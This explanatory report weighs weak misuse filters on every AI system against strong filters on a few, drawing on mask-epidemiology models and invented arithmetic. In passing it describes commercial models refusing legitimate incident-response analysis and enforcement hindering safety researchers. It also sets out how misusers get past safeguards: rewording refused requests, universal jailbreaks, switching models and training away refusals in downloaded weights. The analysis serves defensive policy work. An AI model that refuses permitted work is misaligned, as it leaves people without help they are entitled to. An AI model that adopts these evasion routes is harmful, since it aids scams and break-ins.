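# Weak AI safeguards on every system compared with strong safeguards on a few

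## The two ways to spread safeguards, and how to judge them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm that its developer does not want, such as writing scam emails or breaking into a company's network. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. A filter, for example, inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. Safeguards take staff time and computing power, and they try honest users' patience, so somebody has to decide where to put them. A fixed amount of effort can put a weak filter on nearly every AI system that people use, or a strong filter on a few. A regulator drafting a minimum standard for the whole industry faces this choice, as does a foundation deciding whether to fund a free filter for small developers or more testing of the leading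 models.

The case for weak filters everywhere draws on epidemiology. *To mask or not to mask* (Eikenberry, Mancuso and colleagues, 2020) modelled COVID-19 and found that transmission falls almost in proportion to mask effectiveness multiplied by the share of people who wear one. By that rule, a mask that blocks half of infectious contacts and is worn by 80% of people reduces transmission about twice as much as one that blocks 95% and is worn by 20% (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, compared with 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19).

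Someone who wants a scam email, however, can choose the chatbot with the weakest safeguards and ask again after a refusal, while a virus cannot target the people with the worst masks. Whether the mask result applies to chatbots depends largely on how many people do this.

### The kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, which takes place before release, the developer trains the model on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The tendency to refuse becomes part of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, for instance by rewording the request. Developers collect jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares this work to a game of cat and mouse, because a developer needs examples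 of a failure before it can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. One crowdsourced project gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The worst kind of jailbreak is a universal one, because an attacker can reuse it for many questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the harmful requests that testers try in a given field.

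A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that scores text for harm while the main model runs. An input classifier scores the user's request and an output classifier scores the answer. An answer in coded language can look harmless without the question that prompted it, so Cunningham and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the request and answer together. They then reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one that takes more. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the second stage. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier filter. Its false alarm rate, the fraction of harmless requests that a filter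 blocks, can therefore be at most about 0.05%. These classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not block a scammer's requests.

Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can make in an hour or a day, regardless of content. This slows a spammer who needs 10,000 messages but hardly affects someone who needs one good answer. To ban accounts, the developer has to monitor them for signs of malicious use. Shah and colleagues also suggest a milder version, which restricts users who often set off the monitors. Bans lose the developer customers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that enforcement can also get in the way of people who study AI safety, whose requests may resemble an attacker's.

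An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account, because it ties the account to a real person. Anthropic's check requires a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and typically takes less than five minutes, according to Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic added an ID requirement to its privacy policy in the summer of 2026, SC Media reported in *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A spokesperson said the requirement concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

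Restricted release gives only approved users access to a model or to its more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access for cybersecurity work. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group of partners gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, under stronger verification. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals who want trusted access must pass a government ID check, and those who do not meet OpenAI's account security rules drop back to the standard level. A developer can also withhold a model from the public. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of its most advanced new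 models until its misuse classifiers improved. Johnson (2026) reported the decision in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

One company can use both policies, but it still has to split its budget between them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) paired better baseline safeguards for all users with special access for some.

### What remains when anyone can download the model

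An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most safeguards, such as the developer's filters, run on the provider's servers, so a downloaded copy lacks them.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Present at first, but removable |
| Input and output classifiers | On the provider's servers | Absent unless the user installs them |
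| Rate limits | In the provider's account system | Absent |
| Account bans | In the provider's account system | Absent |
| Identity checks | At sign-up or before certain features | Absent |
| Restricted release | In the developer's control over access | Ended for good |

No one can recall a model's weights after they are released. Refusal training is part of the released model, but a user with some skill can undo it by training the model further. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which lasts better because the model never learns it.

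Open-weight models can be safeguarded in more ways than the table might suggest. Many people use them through a hosting company, which can run its own classifiers and ban customers. Websites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

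### Strength, coverage, displacement and persistence

The strength of a safeguard, written *e*, is the fraction of harmful attempts that it stops. A classifier that blocks 60 of every 100 requests for scam emails has *e* = 0.6 for scams, and may have a different value for malware. Adding a second filter that catches half of what the first one misses raises *e* to 0.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recommends layering safeguards in this way because every current technique is flawed. The gain from a second layer shrinks when the same jailbreak defeats both.

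Coverage, written *c*, is the fraction of misuse attempts that encounter the safeguard. If 30 of 100 scammers use a chatbot with a filter and 70 use one without, *c* = 0.3. Counting systems can mislead, because a filter on nine of ten chatbots covers very little if most misuse happens on the tenth. A safeguard that exists only as advice may also cover very little. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of safeguards that operate while a model runs, lists OpenAI's guidance that businesses building on its models should know who their customers are, and notes that the platform does not enforce it.

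Displacement occurs when blocked misuse moves to another system, site or method, as when a scammer refused by one chatbot opens a second. How much it matters depends on how good the substitute is. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A strong filter on a leading system may therefore restrict access to an ability for only some months before people can download a model that has it.

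Misusers also differ in persistence. A casual misuser uses whatever system is handy and gives up when it refuses, like someone who asks a chatbot for a fake doctor's note and drops the idea after a refusal. A determined misuser tries again, switches systems or spends money to get through. For example, a fraud gang might reword its request for a week and then rent a server to run an open-weight model. The line between the two is blurry, and the same person may give up easily on a prank but persist when money is involved.

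### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Saying that a safeguard "works" can mean that it reduces the chance that one request or one user gets through, the number of harmful acts in the whole population, or the total harm those acts do.

The chance that a single request gets past a safeguard can be far lower than the chance that a skilled user with enough time eventually does. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack a system protected by an exchange classifier. In 226,000 queries, the testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities, fewer than one per 100,000 queries. But one of them was a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

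Results for individuals and populations can also differ. *A modelling framework to assess the likely effectiveness of facemasks* (Stutt, Retkute and colleagues, 2020) found that masks could benefit the population even when they raised the wearer's own risk.

An invented example shows all three outcomes. Suppose there are ten AI systems. Every month, 1,000 casual misusers, 100 on each system, each try to write a scam that costs its victim $1,000. In the same month, ten determined misusers each want help with a network break-in that costs $1 million, and only the two most capable systems can give it. Without safeguards everyone succeeds, and the damage is $11 million a month.

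The first policy puts a weak filter, with *e* = 0.5, on all ten systems. Half of the casual misusers give up, but all ten determined ones repeat their request until it works. The second policy puts a filter on only the two most capable systems. This filter stops 95% of requests, and only two of the ten determined misusers get past it, however often they try.

| Outcome | Weak filter on all ten systems | Strong filter on two systems |
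|---|---|---|
| Chance that one request gets past a filter | 50% | 5% |
| Harmful acts per month | 510 | 812 |
| Total damage per month | $10.5 million | $2.81 million |

The 812 acts in the last column are 800 scams on the eight unfiltered systems, 10 scams that get past the strong filter and 2 break-ins. A developer that tests its own filter measures only the first row, where the strong filter looks ten times better. An agency that counted incidents would prefer the weak filters. The strong filters are better by almost four to one when measured by damage, because one break-in does as much damage as 1,000 scams.

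The ranking depends on what the systems without filters can do. Suppose one of the eight unfiltered systems improves enough to help with break-ins. All ten determined misusers move to it, and the strong policy then results in 820 acts and $10.81 million in damage. That is about 60% more acts and about 3% more damage than under the weak policy, even though the strong filter still stops 95% of the requests that reach it.

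To fill in such a table for a real decision, one first has to know whether the harm spreads. A disease outbreak shrinks once its reproduction number *R*, the average number of new infections that one infection causes, falls below 1, so a modest cut in transmission can end it. A scam email does not usually turn its victim into a scammer, and where harm does not multiply, a filter prevents only the harm from the attempts it blocks. One also has to know how strong each available filter is, how many false alarms it raises and how much computing power it uses. Two other inputs are displacement, the share of blocked attempts that succeed somewhere else, and persistence, the number of times a blocked person tries again. Coverage has to be achievable, since no one can add a filter to weights that people have already downloaded. Severity includes both the damage from one success and how unevenly that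 damage is distributed. In the example, 1% of the misusers account for about 90% of the harm.

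## What the mask studies found

Masks slow an outbreak by lowering its reproduction number, *R*, which has to fall below 1 for the outbreak to shrink. The starting value, *R0*, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody wears a mask or is immune. A 10% cut in transmission ends an outbreak with an *R* of 1.05, but an outbreak with an *R* of 2.5 keeps growing quickly.

Masks filter in two directions. Outward filtering stops virus that an infected wearer breathes out, and inward filtering stops virus that a healthy wearer would otherwise breathe in. If both people in a conversation wear masks, the virus has to get through both masks.

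### How two masks combine

Suppose that people mix at random and that a fraction *c* of them always wear a mask of strength *e*, which cuts the chance of infection by *e* in each direction. A wearer is then 1 − *e* times as likely as a non-wearer to catch the virus. An infected wearer also passes it to 1 − *e* times as many people. Together, these effects mean that a wearer adds (1 − *e*)² times as many infections to the outbreak as a non-wearer does. Averaging over everyone gives

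*R* = *R0*[(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *e*)²] = *R0*[1 − *c*·*e*(2 − *e*)].

The square appears because each person can both catch the virus and pass it on, and nothing similar happens when a chatbot user writes a scam email.

Masks protect their wearers, so infected people are less likely than everyone else to be mask wearers. Applying the average filtering twice, which gives *R0*(1 − *c*·*e*)², ignores this difference and overstates the benefit of partial coverage.

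For a fixed product *c*·*e*, the weaker and more widespread mask cuts *R* more, since 2 − *e* grows as *e* falls. If the product is 0.2, a 20% effective mask on everyone cuts *R* by 36%, while an 80% effective mask on a quarter of people cuts it by 24%. When everyone wears the weak mask, every transmission has to pass through two masks, and the second still has most of the virus left to filter. When a quarter of people wear the strong mask, more than half of all contacts involve no mask. If two wearers do meet, the first mask stops most of the virus and leaves little for the second to filter.

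Whether an outbreak shrinks depends on the starting value of *R* as much as on the masks. Worby and Chang (2020), in *Face mask use in the general population and optimal resource allocation*, calculated that giving everyone a 5% effective mask lowers *R* from 2.5 to 2.26. Giving a tenth of people a 95% effective mask lowers it to 2.25, although *c*·*e* is nearly twice as high (0.095 compared with 0.05). If *R0* is 1.5, giving everyone a 20% effective mask lowers *R* to 0.96, so the outbreak shrinks. Giving 30% of people a 95% effective mask lowers it only to 1.05, so the outbreak keeps growing slowly, even though *c*·*e* is again higher (0.285 compared with 0.20).

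*R* alone does not determine how many people fall ill, however. The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic gives the share of people who eventually catch the virus, assuming that infection brings lasting immunity and nobody changes their behaviour. Without masks, that share is 89% for *R0* = 2.5 and 58% for *R0* = 1.5. With masks it looks like this:

| *R0* and masks | *R* with masks | Wearers infected | Non-wearers infected | All people infected |
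|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, with a 5% mask on everyone | 2.26 | 85% | None exist | 85% |
| 2.5, with a 95% mask on 10% of people | 2.25 | 9% | 85% | 78% |
| 1.5, with a 20% mask on everyone | 0.96 | Close to 0% | None exist | Close to 0% |
| 1.5, with a 95% mask on 30% of people | 1.05 | 0.5% | 10% | 7% |

In the faster epidemic the two policies have nearly the same *R*, but the strong masks prevent more infections. The virus reaches almost everyone who can easily catch it, so the number of infections depends mainly on how many people are hard to infect. The strong masks prevent more infections even when coverage multiplied by effectiveness is the same for both policies. A 9.5% effective mask on everyone would lower *R* to 2.05, well below the 2.25 with strong masks, but 81% of people would still catch the virus.

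In the slower epidemic, the weak masks work better because they push *R* below 1. Each one does little for its wearer, who still breathes in 80% of the virus in any encounter, while someone in a 95% mask breathes in only 5%. But under the weak policy there are soon very few infected people to meet. The mask that protects its wearer better can therefore belong to the policy that lets the outbreak continue.

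If everyone wears a mask, the strength it needs depends on how contagious the virus is. *R* falls below 1 when the mask's strength, *e*, is greater than 1 − 1/√*R0*, which is about 18% for *R0* = 1.5, 37% for 2.5 and 59% for 6.

### What the epidemic models found

Eikenberry and colleagues used a fuller model of COVID-19 in which masks filtered the virus in both directions. They split the population into wearers and non-wearers, and people in each group could move from susceptible to infected and then to recovery, hospital or death. The model assumed that people without symptoms were half as infectious as people with them, and that hospital patients infected nobody outside. The team simulated 18 months of an epidemic in a population of one million, starting with 50 infected people, and varied how effective the masks were and how many people wore them.

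To find how transmission depends on strength times coverage, the study calculated the contact rate that would have produced each simulated epidemic in a model without masks. Masks that were 20% effective and reached 80% of people cut this equivalent rate by about a third, and masks that were 50% effective and reached half the population roughly halved it. The two-mask formula, which describes only the start of an outbreak, gives smaller cuts of 29% and 38%.

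In the simulations, giving moderately good masks to more people also usually helped slightly more than giving better masks to the same people. The same is true in the formula. If half the population wears masks that are 50% effective, raising coverage to 60% lowers *R* from 62.5% of *R0* to 55%, while raising effectiveness to 60% lowers it only to 58%.

Deaths responded far less evenly. Eikenberry and colleagues fitted their model to deaths in New York and Washington state up to April 2, 2020. They then simulated the next 60 days, assuming that 80% of people in each state put on masks on April 2. Their fitted values imply an *R0* of about 6.6 in New York and 2.4 in Washington. The table shows their results, assuming that only masks change the contact rate, alongside the *R* given by the two-mask formula.

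| Mask strength, worn by 80% | New York: *R* with masks | New York: deaths prevented | Washington: *R* with masks | Washington: deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7 | 1.8% | 1.7 | 65% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 17% | 0.95 | 91% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 55% | 0.55 | 95% |

The same weak mask, 20% effective, prevented 65% of deaths in Washington but only 1.8% in New York. Infections multiply from one round to the next, so the effect of a cut in *R* compounds. The epidemic in Washington was slow enough for this to matter within two months, but in New York the virus was spreading so fast that the mask hardly delayed it.

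Percentages can mislead here too. The 1.8% in New York was 4,419 people. When the team assumed instead that contacts were already falling for other reasons, the weak mask prevented 9% of deaths in New York and 24% in Washington, but the 24% was only 410 people because Washington's epidemic was about to peak anyway. Eikenberry and colleagues called these scenarios purely hypothetical and thought that most of the projected death tolls were worst cases. They also found that masks did little if they were introduced close to when the epidemic would otherwise have peaked.

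*Evaluation of different types of face masks to limit the spread* (Gurbaxani, Hill and colleagues, 2022) used laboratory measurements in which an N95 respirator, the tight-fitting type that hospitals use, stopped 96% of outgoing virus and a cloth mask stopped 49%. The team assumed that each protects its wearer half as well as it protects others, and that people under 65 wear masks at 70% of the rate of older people. With *R0* = 2.5, cloth masks cut infections over six months by 55% when 75% of older people wore them. Respirators cut infections by 57% when 50% of older people wore them, but by only 23% when 25% did. Masks twice as strong could therefore make up for a third less coverage, but not for two-thirds less.

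Gurbaxani and colleagues also compared wearers with non-wearers in the same modeled population. After two months, people in respirators caught the virus at 47% of the rate of unmasked people, and people in cloth masks at 69%. For a variant as contagious as Delta, with an *R0* of 6, wearers kept roughly the same relative advantage, but even very wide use of respirators no longer stopped the outbreak.

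Coverage in the formula is the share of people who wear a mask whenever they could catch or spread the virus, but people take masks off to eat and at home. *Face masks and COVID-19* reports that Hong Kong had several epidemics despite universal mask use from January 2020. Most of the large clusters started in places where people did not wear masks, such as restaurants, gyms and workers' dormitories, and transmission within households added many more cases.

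### Giving the best masks to the right people

A government with only enough good masks for 10% of its population can choose who gets them, and Worby and Chang modelled that choice. In their model, 7.6% of the population was elderly, meaning 70 or older. Among people who developed symptoms, 9.7% of the elderly died, compared with 1.3% of younger people. They simulated giving a limited stock of surgical masks to people at random, to the elderly first, to people who had tested positive, or to a mixture of the last two groups.

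Distributing masks at random was usually a poor choice. Giving them to the elderly first prevented only slightly more infections but considerably more deaths. This advantage mostly disappeared when masks were plentiful, because the elderly would have received them anyway.

Reserving every mask for detected cases also worked badly, because many infected people never learn that they have the virus. With masks that halved outward transmission, this policy prevented at most 10% of deaths. Having masks for more than 30% of the population didn't prevent more deaths, because every detected case already had one. If the masks were good at stopping outgoing virus, dividing them between detected cases and the elderly worked best.

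Worby and Chang then added cloth coverings for everyone else, which they assumed were a third as effective as surgical masks. Universal coverings alone prevented 3–5% of deaths, a small effect but comparable to that of targeted surgical masks when there were only enough for 10% of the population. Combining the two policies at least doubled the benefit of coverings alone. The coverings reduced transmission from people who did not know they were infected, and the surgical masks protected the people most likely to die and contained the known cases.

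Eikenberry and colleagues recommended masks for as close to everyone as possible, but they also suggested highly effective masks for shop workers and others who meet hundreds of people a day. Such workers can catch the virus from many customers and pass it to many more, so they affect the outbreak more than the random-mixing formula accounts for.

### Testing the models against trials

Modellers have to assume how well masks work and how faithfully people wear them. Trials can check both, but researchers have to assign masks to whole communities to test the claim about populations. If they give masks to scattered individuals, those people's neighbours remain unmasked, and the trial measures only how well a mask protects its wearer, not the combined effect when both people in an encounter wear one.

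Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, tested mask promotion across 600 villages in rural Bangladesh with 342,183 adults. They paired similar villages and randomly picked one of each pair for an eight-week campaign. Staff handed out free masks, reminded unmasked people in public to wear one, and recruited imams and other local leaders to set an example. Observers in plain clothes found that 42.3% of adults wore masks properly in the campaign villages, compared with 13.3% in the others.

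The main outcome was the share of people who reported COVID-like symptoms and then tested positive for antibodies. It was 0.68% in the campaign villages and 0.76% in the others. After statistical adjustment, the ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.00, which means that any reduction from zero to 18% fits the data reasonably well. Abaluck and colleagues argued that near-universal mask use might have several times the effect, since their campaign persuaded only 29 more people in every 100 to wear a mask.

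Most of the money went on staff to persuade people to wear masks, and the masks alone would have cost about a twentieth as much. An early pilot had free masks and local role models but no personal reminders. By comparing it with the full campaign, the researchers estimated that reminders accounted for 19 points of the 29-point increase in mask use. Text messages, pledges and rewards for villages had no detectable effect. Three to four months later, mask use in the campaign villages was still 10 points higher than in the others.

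Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) challenged the result in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*. In the raw data they counted 1,086 symptomatic infections in the campaign villages and 1,106 in the others, a difference of 20. The rates differed more because staff had enrolled 170,497 people in the campaign villages and 156,938 in the others. Staff who knew which villages would get masks recorded households as absent 1.4 times as often in the other villages. Chikina and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with masks having a modest effect or none.

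The recruitment imbalance is a serious flaw, but it probably does not explain the whole result. If it did, the 13,559 extra people in the campaign villages would have added no infections, when people at average risk would have added nearly 100. Self-reporting is harder to rule out as a cause, because only people who reported symptoms could give blood, and a campaign about COVID-19 may have changed what people reported.

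Two European trials assigned surgical masks to individuals, so they measured only how well masks protect the wearer. In spring 2020, Bundgaard and colleagues gave 3,030 adults in Denmark 50 masks each and advised them to wear one around other people outside the home (*Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*). After a month, 1.8% of them had caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of a control group. The data were consistent with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase.

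The Norwegian trial lasted two weeks in early 2023. Among participants assigned to wear masks in public, 8.9% reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others, according to BMJ Group's *Wearing a face mask in public spaces cuts risk*. However, *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference in self-reported COVID-19. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health acknowledged in *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection* that more participants dropped out of the mask group (20.7%) than the other group (13.7%).

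| Trial and mask | Who received masks | Increase in wearing | Outcome | Ratio to control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, surgical | Whole villages | 30 points | Symptoms and antibodies | 0.89 (0.78–1.00) |
| Bangladesh, cloth | Whole villages | 26 points | Symptoms and antibodies | 0.94 (0.78–1.10) |
| Denmark, surgical | Individuals | No direct observation | Infection | 0.82 (0.54–1.23) |
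| Norway, surgical | Individuals | No direct observation | Self-reported COVID-19 | 1.07 (0.58–1.98) |

The ratios for Denmark and Norway are odds ratios, which are close to ordinary risk ratios when few people fall ill.

Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023), in *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, pooled trials of medical or surgical masks for Cochrane, a publisher of medical evidence reviews. Across nine community trials, the risk of an illness resembling influenza or COVID-19 was 0.95 times as high with masks as without (95% confidence interval 0.84–1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, the ratio was 1.01 (0.72–1.42). They concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to either outcome, but added that poor adherence and a high risk of bias prevented firm conclusions.

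Many commentators took this as proof that masks do not work. In Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023), editor-in-chief Karla Soares-Weiser called that reading inaccurate. She wrote that the trials tested campaigns to promote masks, and that their results were inconclusive. Cochrane sought to reword the review's abstract and plain-language summary, but dropped the plan in June 2024 after discussions with the reviewers.

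*Yes, masks reduce the risk of spreading COVID*, a critique in The Conversation, objected to pooling the trials at all, because trials should be averaged only if they test the same question in the same way. The two-mask formula partly supports this objection. A trial of scattered individuals doesn't measure the protection from other people's masks, so averaging it with a trial of whole villages obscures the effect that matters most for universal masking.

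In five trials, most of them in hospitals, Jefferson and colleagues also found no clear advantage of N95 respirators, the stronger protection, over surgical masks against laboratory-confirmed influenza (ratio 1.10, 0.90–1.34). A large difference between the two in the laboratory can therefore shrink in use. In one of the trials, 42% of people wearing respirators reported discomfort, compared with 10% of those wearing medical masks.

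Later work has not settled the matter. *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2*, a systematic review of studies up to June 2023, treats the benefit of masks in controlled settings as well established but describes the real-world evidence as limited and mixed. *Understanding and addressing the obstacles to a trial of face masks*, a feasibility study for a trial in schools, names poor adherence as one of the biggest limitations of the evidence so far.

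### How far the trials support cloth masks

The claim about poor masks on nearly everyone is mostly about cloth masks, for which the evidence is thinner than for surgical masks. In the Bangladeshi trial, the cloth masks filtered 37% of particles in the laboratory and the surgical masks 95%. The interval for the 6% reduction in the cloth villages includes both no effect and an effect as large as that of surgical masks. The trial had half as many cloth villages as surgical villages, which made the cloth estimate less precise.

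Two other results from the trial are more favourable to cloth masks. Reported symptoms fell by about 9% in the cloth villages, and the interval just excludes no effect. Only 40% of people with symptoms agreed to give blood. When Abaluck and colleagues assumed the rest would have tested positive at the average rate, instead of leaving them out, the estimated reduction in infections for cloth rose to 11% (interval 1% to 21%). They saw no obvious reason to prefer one method to the other when estimating effects by age. Chikina and colleagues, who used a different statistical test, found no significant effect on infections for either type of mask. They found a significant fall in reported symptoms in the surgical-mask villages but not in the cloth ones.

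Given the observed increases in mask wearing, and with filtration as a rough measure of strength, the formula predicts that surgical masks would cut transmission by about 30% and cloth masks by about 15%. The measured reductions in infections were much smaller, at 11% and 6%, but their ratio was also close to two to one. The match could easily be luck, since the cloth estimate is consistent with no effect.

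Nanque, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness*, tested only cloth masks. Their trial had 39,574 participants in Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau. People in 90 neighbourhoods received two masks each, and people in 91 others received none until later. The odds of a COVID-like illness were 0.81 times as high in the neighbourhoods that received masks first, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.15, so the masks may have had no effect.

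The trial had little chance of finding a larger effect, because handing out masks barely changed how many people wore one. Guinea-Bissau already required masks in public. In interviews, 99% of participants said they used masks, but observers saw only about 40% of people wearing them, and the share was just 3 percentage points higher where the team had handed them out. Half of the wearers left their nose or mouth uncovered. Among control-group participants who named a type, two-thirds wore medical masks, so the trial partly compared cloth masks with better ones. The fabric stopped only 11–19% of small test particles, although the droplets of a sneeze are larger and easier to catch.

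Neither trial came close to the 80% or 100% coverage in the models, and neither compared weak masks on everyone with strong masks on a few. The case for weak masks on everyone therefore comes mainly from transmission models and laboratory tests of filtering. One trial provides weak evidence that cloth masks have any effect outside the laboratory.

In Bangladesh, planners could choose the stronger masks without reducing coverage. The surgical masks cost $0.13 each and the cloth ones $0.50, and villagers wore the surgical masks at least as often. After ten washes with soap and water, the surgical masks still filtered 76% of particles, twice as much as the cloth masks.

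## The same calculation for AI misuse

Giving everyone a weak mask works well in the epidemic models because the virus often has to get through two masks, each prevented infection also prevents the ones it would have caused, and the virus cannot seek out people without masks. None of these reasons applies when a person asks a chatbot for a scam email.

The request meets only the chatbot's own safeguards, so the square in the mask formula disappears. The same thing happens in models of vaccines that make people less likely to catch a disease but no less likely to pass it on. In *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025), the effect of such a vaccine on *R* depended only on coverage multiplied by efficacy.

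Without onward spread, a 10% cut in successful scams just leaves the other 90%. A computer worm is different, because the harm itself spreads.

A scammer can also try several models. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that the choice of model affected how much information people got far more than the choice of jailbreak did (a range of 2.98 compared with 0.04 in the study's regression). Even the most helpful models rarely gave more than a basic internet search would. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that attackers refused by one model will probably try others, so security depends heavily on the weakest models they can access.

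People also learn from refusals. A scammer can drop the phrase that set off the filter and ask again a minute later, whereas a virus evolves over months and doesn't change because one mask stopped it.

An opponent who picks the target changes where protection should go. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how to divide a limited budget among threatened sites, assuming that each extra dollar spent at a site reduces damage there by the same amount. The best plan against chance events puts the money where it reduces damage most, while the best plan against a deliberate attacker spreads it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. This reason to spread safeguards is separate from the one about two masks. It doesn't mean spreading them evenly, because the weakest site may need most of the money.

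### If blocked people give up

The misuse formulas below are this report's own arithmetic with invented values, not findings from a published study. They calculate the share of plans that still succeed, counting each person's plan once no matter how many requests it takes.

Suppose that everyone asks once and gives up if the system refuses. A fraction 1 − *c* of people meet no filter and succeed. Among the fraction *c* who meet a filter of strength *e*, a share 1 − *e* gets through. The total is

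(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *c*·*e*.

Two policies therefore prevent the same amount of misuse if coverage multiplied by effectiveness is the same for both. A filter that blocks 20% of all misuse attempts leaves 80% of misuse in place, and so does a filter that blocks 80% of attempts but covers only a quarter of them. With masks, the weak but widespread option did better.

Suppose the strong filters cover 40% of harmful requests and stop 95% of those, so *c*·*e* = 0.38. The weak filters cover every system and stop 30% of harmful requests, so their strength *w* is 0.3. If nobody tries again, 62% of plans succeed under the strong policy and 70% under the weak one.

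### If blocked people try elsewhere

Under the strong policy, some systems have no filter. Let *s* be the share of blocked people who move to one of them and get what they want there. The strong filters block *c*·*e* of all plans, and *c*·*e*·*s* of these succeed after all, which leaves

1 − *c*·*e*(1 − *s*).

Under the weak policy there is no unfiltered system to move to. If a share *s* of blocked people try once more, they meet another weak filter, which lets 1 − *w* of them through. The share of plans that succeed is then

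1 − *w* + *w*·*s*(1 − *w*).

If a share *s* of people try again after every refusal, each round adds a smaller group of successes, and the sum is (1 − *w*)(1 + *ws* + (*ws*)² + …), or

(1 − *w*)/(1 − *w*·*s*).

The table applies these formulas to the example. Its last column shows what happens if people blocked under the strong policy choose their next system at random, so that 40% of them meet a strong filter again.

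| What blocked people do | Weak filters everywhere | Strong filters on a few, people go to an unfiltered system | Strong filters on a few, people choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 80% try once more | 87% | 92% | 81% |
| 80% try again after every refusal | 92% | 92% | 89% |

When 80% of blocked people try once more on another system, weak filters on every system stop more people overall than strong filters on a few. The strong filters block more people at first, but 80% of those people then succeed on systems without filters. People blocked by a weak filter face another one on the next system, which stops 30% of those who try again.

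Retries help people get past the weak filters, but make no difference to people who move to an unfiltered system, because the first move has already worked. In the example, the weak policy is better with one retry if *s* is above 47%. With unlimited retries, it is better if *s* is above 70%, but by that point the difference hardly matters. At *s* = 0.8, for example, the weak filters then prevent 7.9% of misuse and the strong ones 7.6%, and both figures fall to zero as *s* approaches 1.

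If people choose a system at random, the strong policy does better in every row. Only the average chance of a refusal matters then, and it is 38% under the strong policy and 30% under the weak one. The weak policy's advantage depends on people knowing, or quickly finding out, which systems have no filter.

That can be easy, as one company with a legitimate purpose found. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems that it disclosed in July 2026. Commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so the staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves.

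A small gap in coverage can also undo the weak policy if blocked people can find it. Suppose weak filters cover 95% of misuse attempts and 80% of blocked people find an unfiltered system. Then 94% of plans succeed, slightly more than under the strong policy, even though that policy leaves 60% of attempts uncovered.

The strong policy works much better if only the filtered systems are capable enough for the task, because it then covers that task completely. With one retry at *s* = 0.8, 9% of plans succeed under the strong policy, compared with 87% under the weak policy. A planner therefore has to work out coverage separately for each kind of misuse.

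A single value of *s* also hides differences between people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by estimating how long each misuser would be willing to spend and comparing that with the time testers need to get past the safeguards. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time. The added time is based on how long a separate team needs to get around identity checks.

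Differences in persistence between people can change the ranking. Suppose *s* = 0.8 because 80% of people never give up and 20% give up at the first refusal. With unlimited retries, everyone in the persistent group succeeds under either policy. The strong filters stop more of the others, so 92% of plans succeed under the strong policy and 94% under the weak one.

### When one success is enough

Some people need only one good answer. If a filter stops each try with probability *w*, regardless of what happened before, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

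1 − *w*ⁿ.

With *w* = 0.5, at least one of five tries succeeds 97% of the time. With *w* = 0.999, that falls to 0.5%, but someone who can make 693 tries still has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Measures that limit the number of tries, such as account bans, therefore help even when the filter is very strong.

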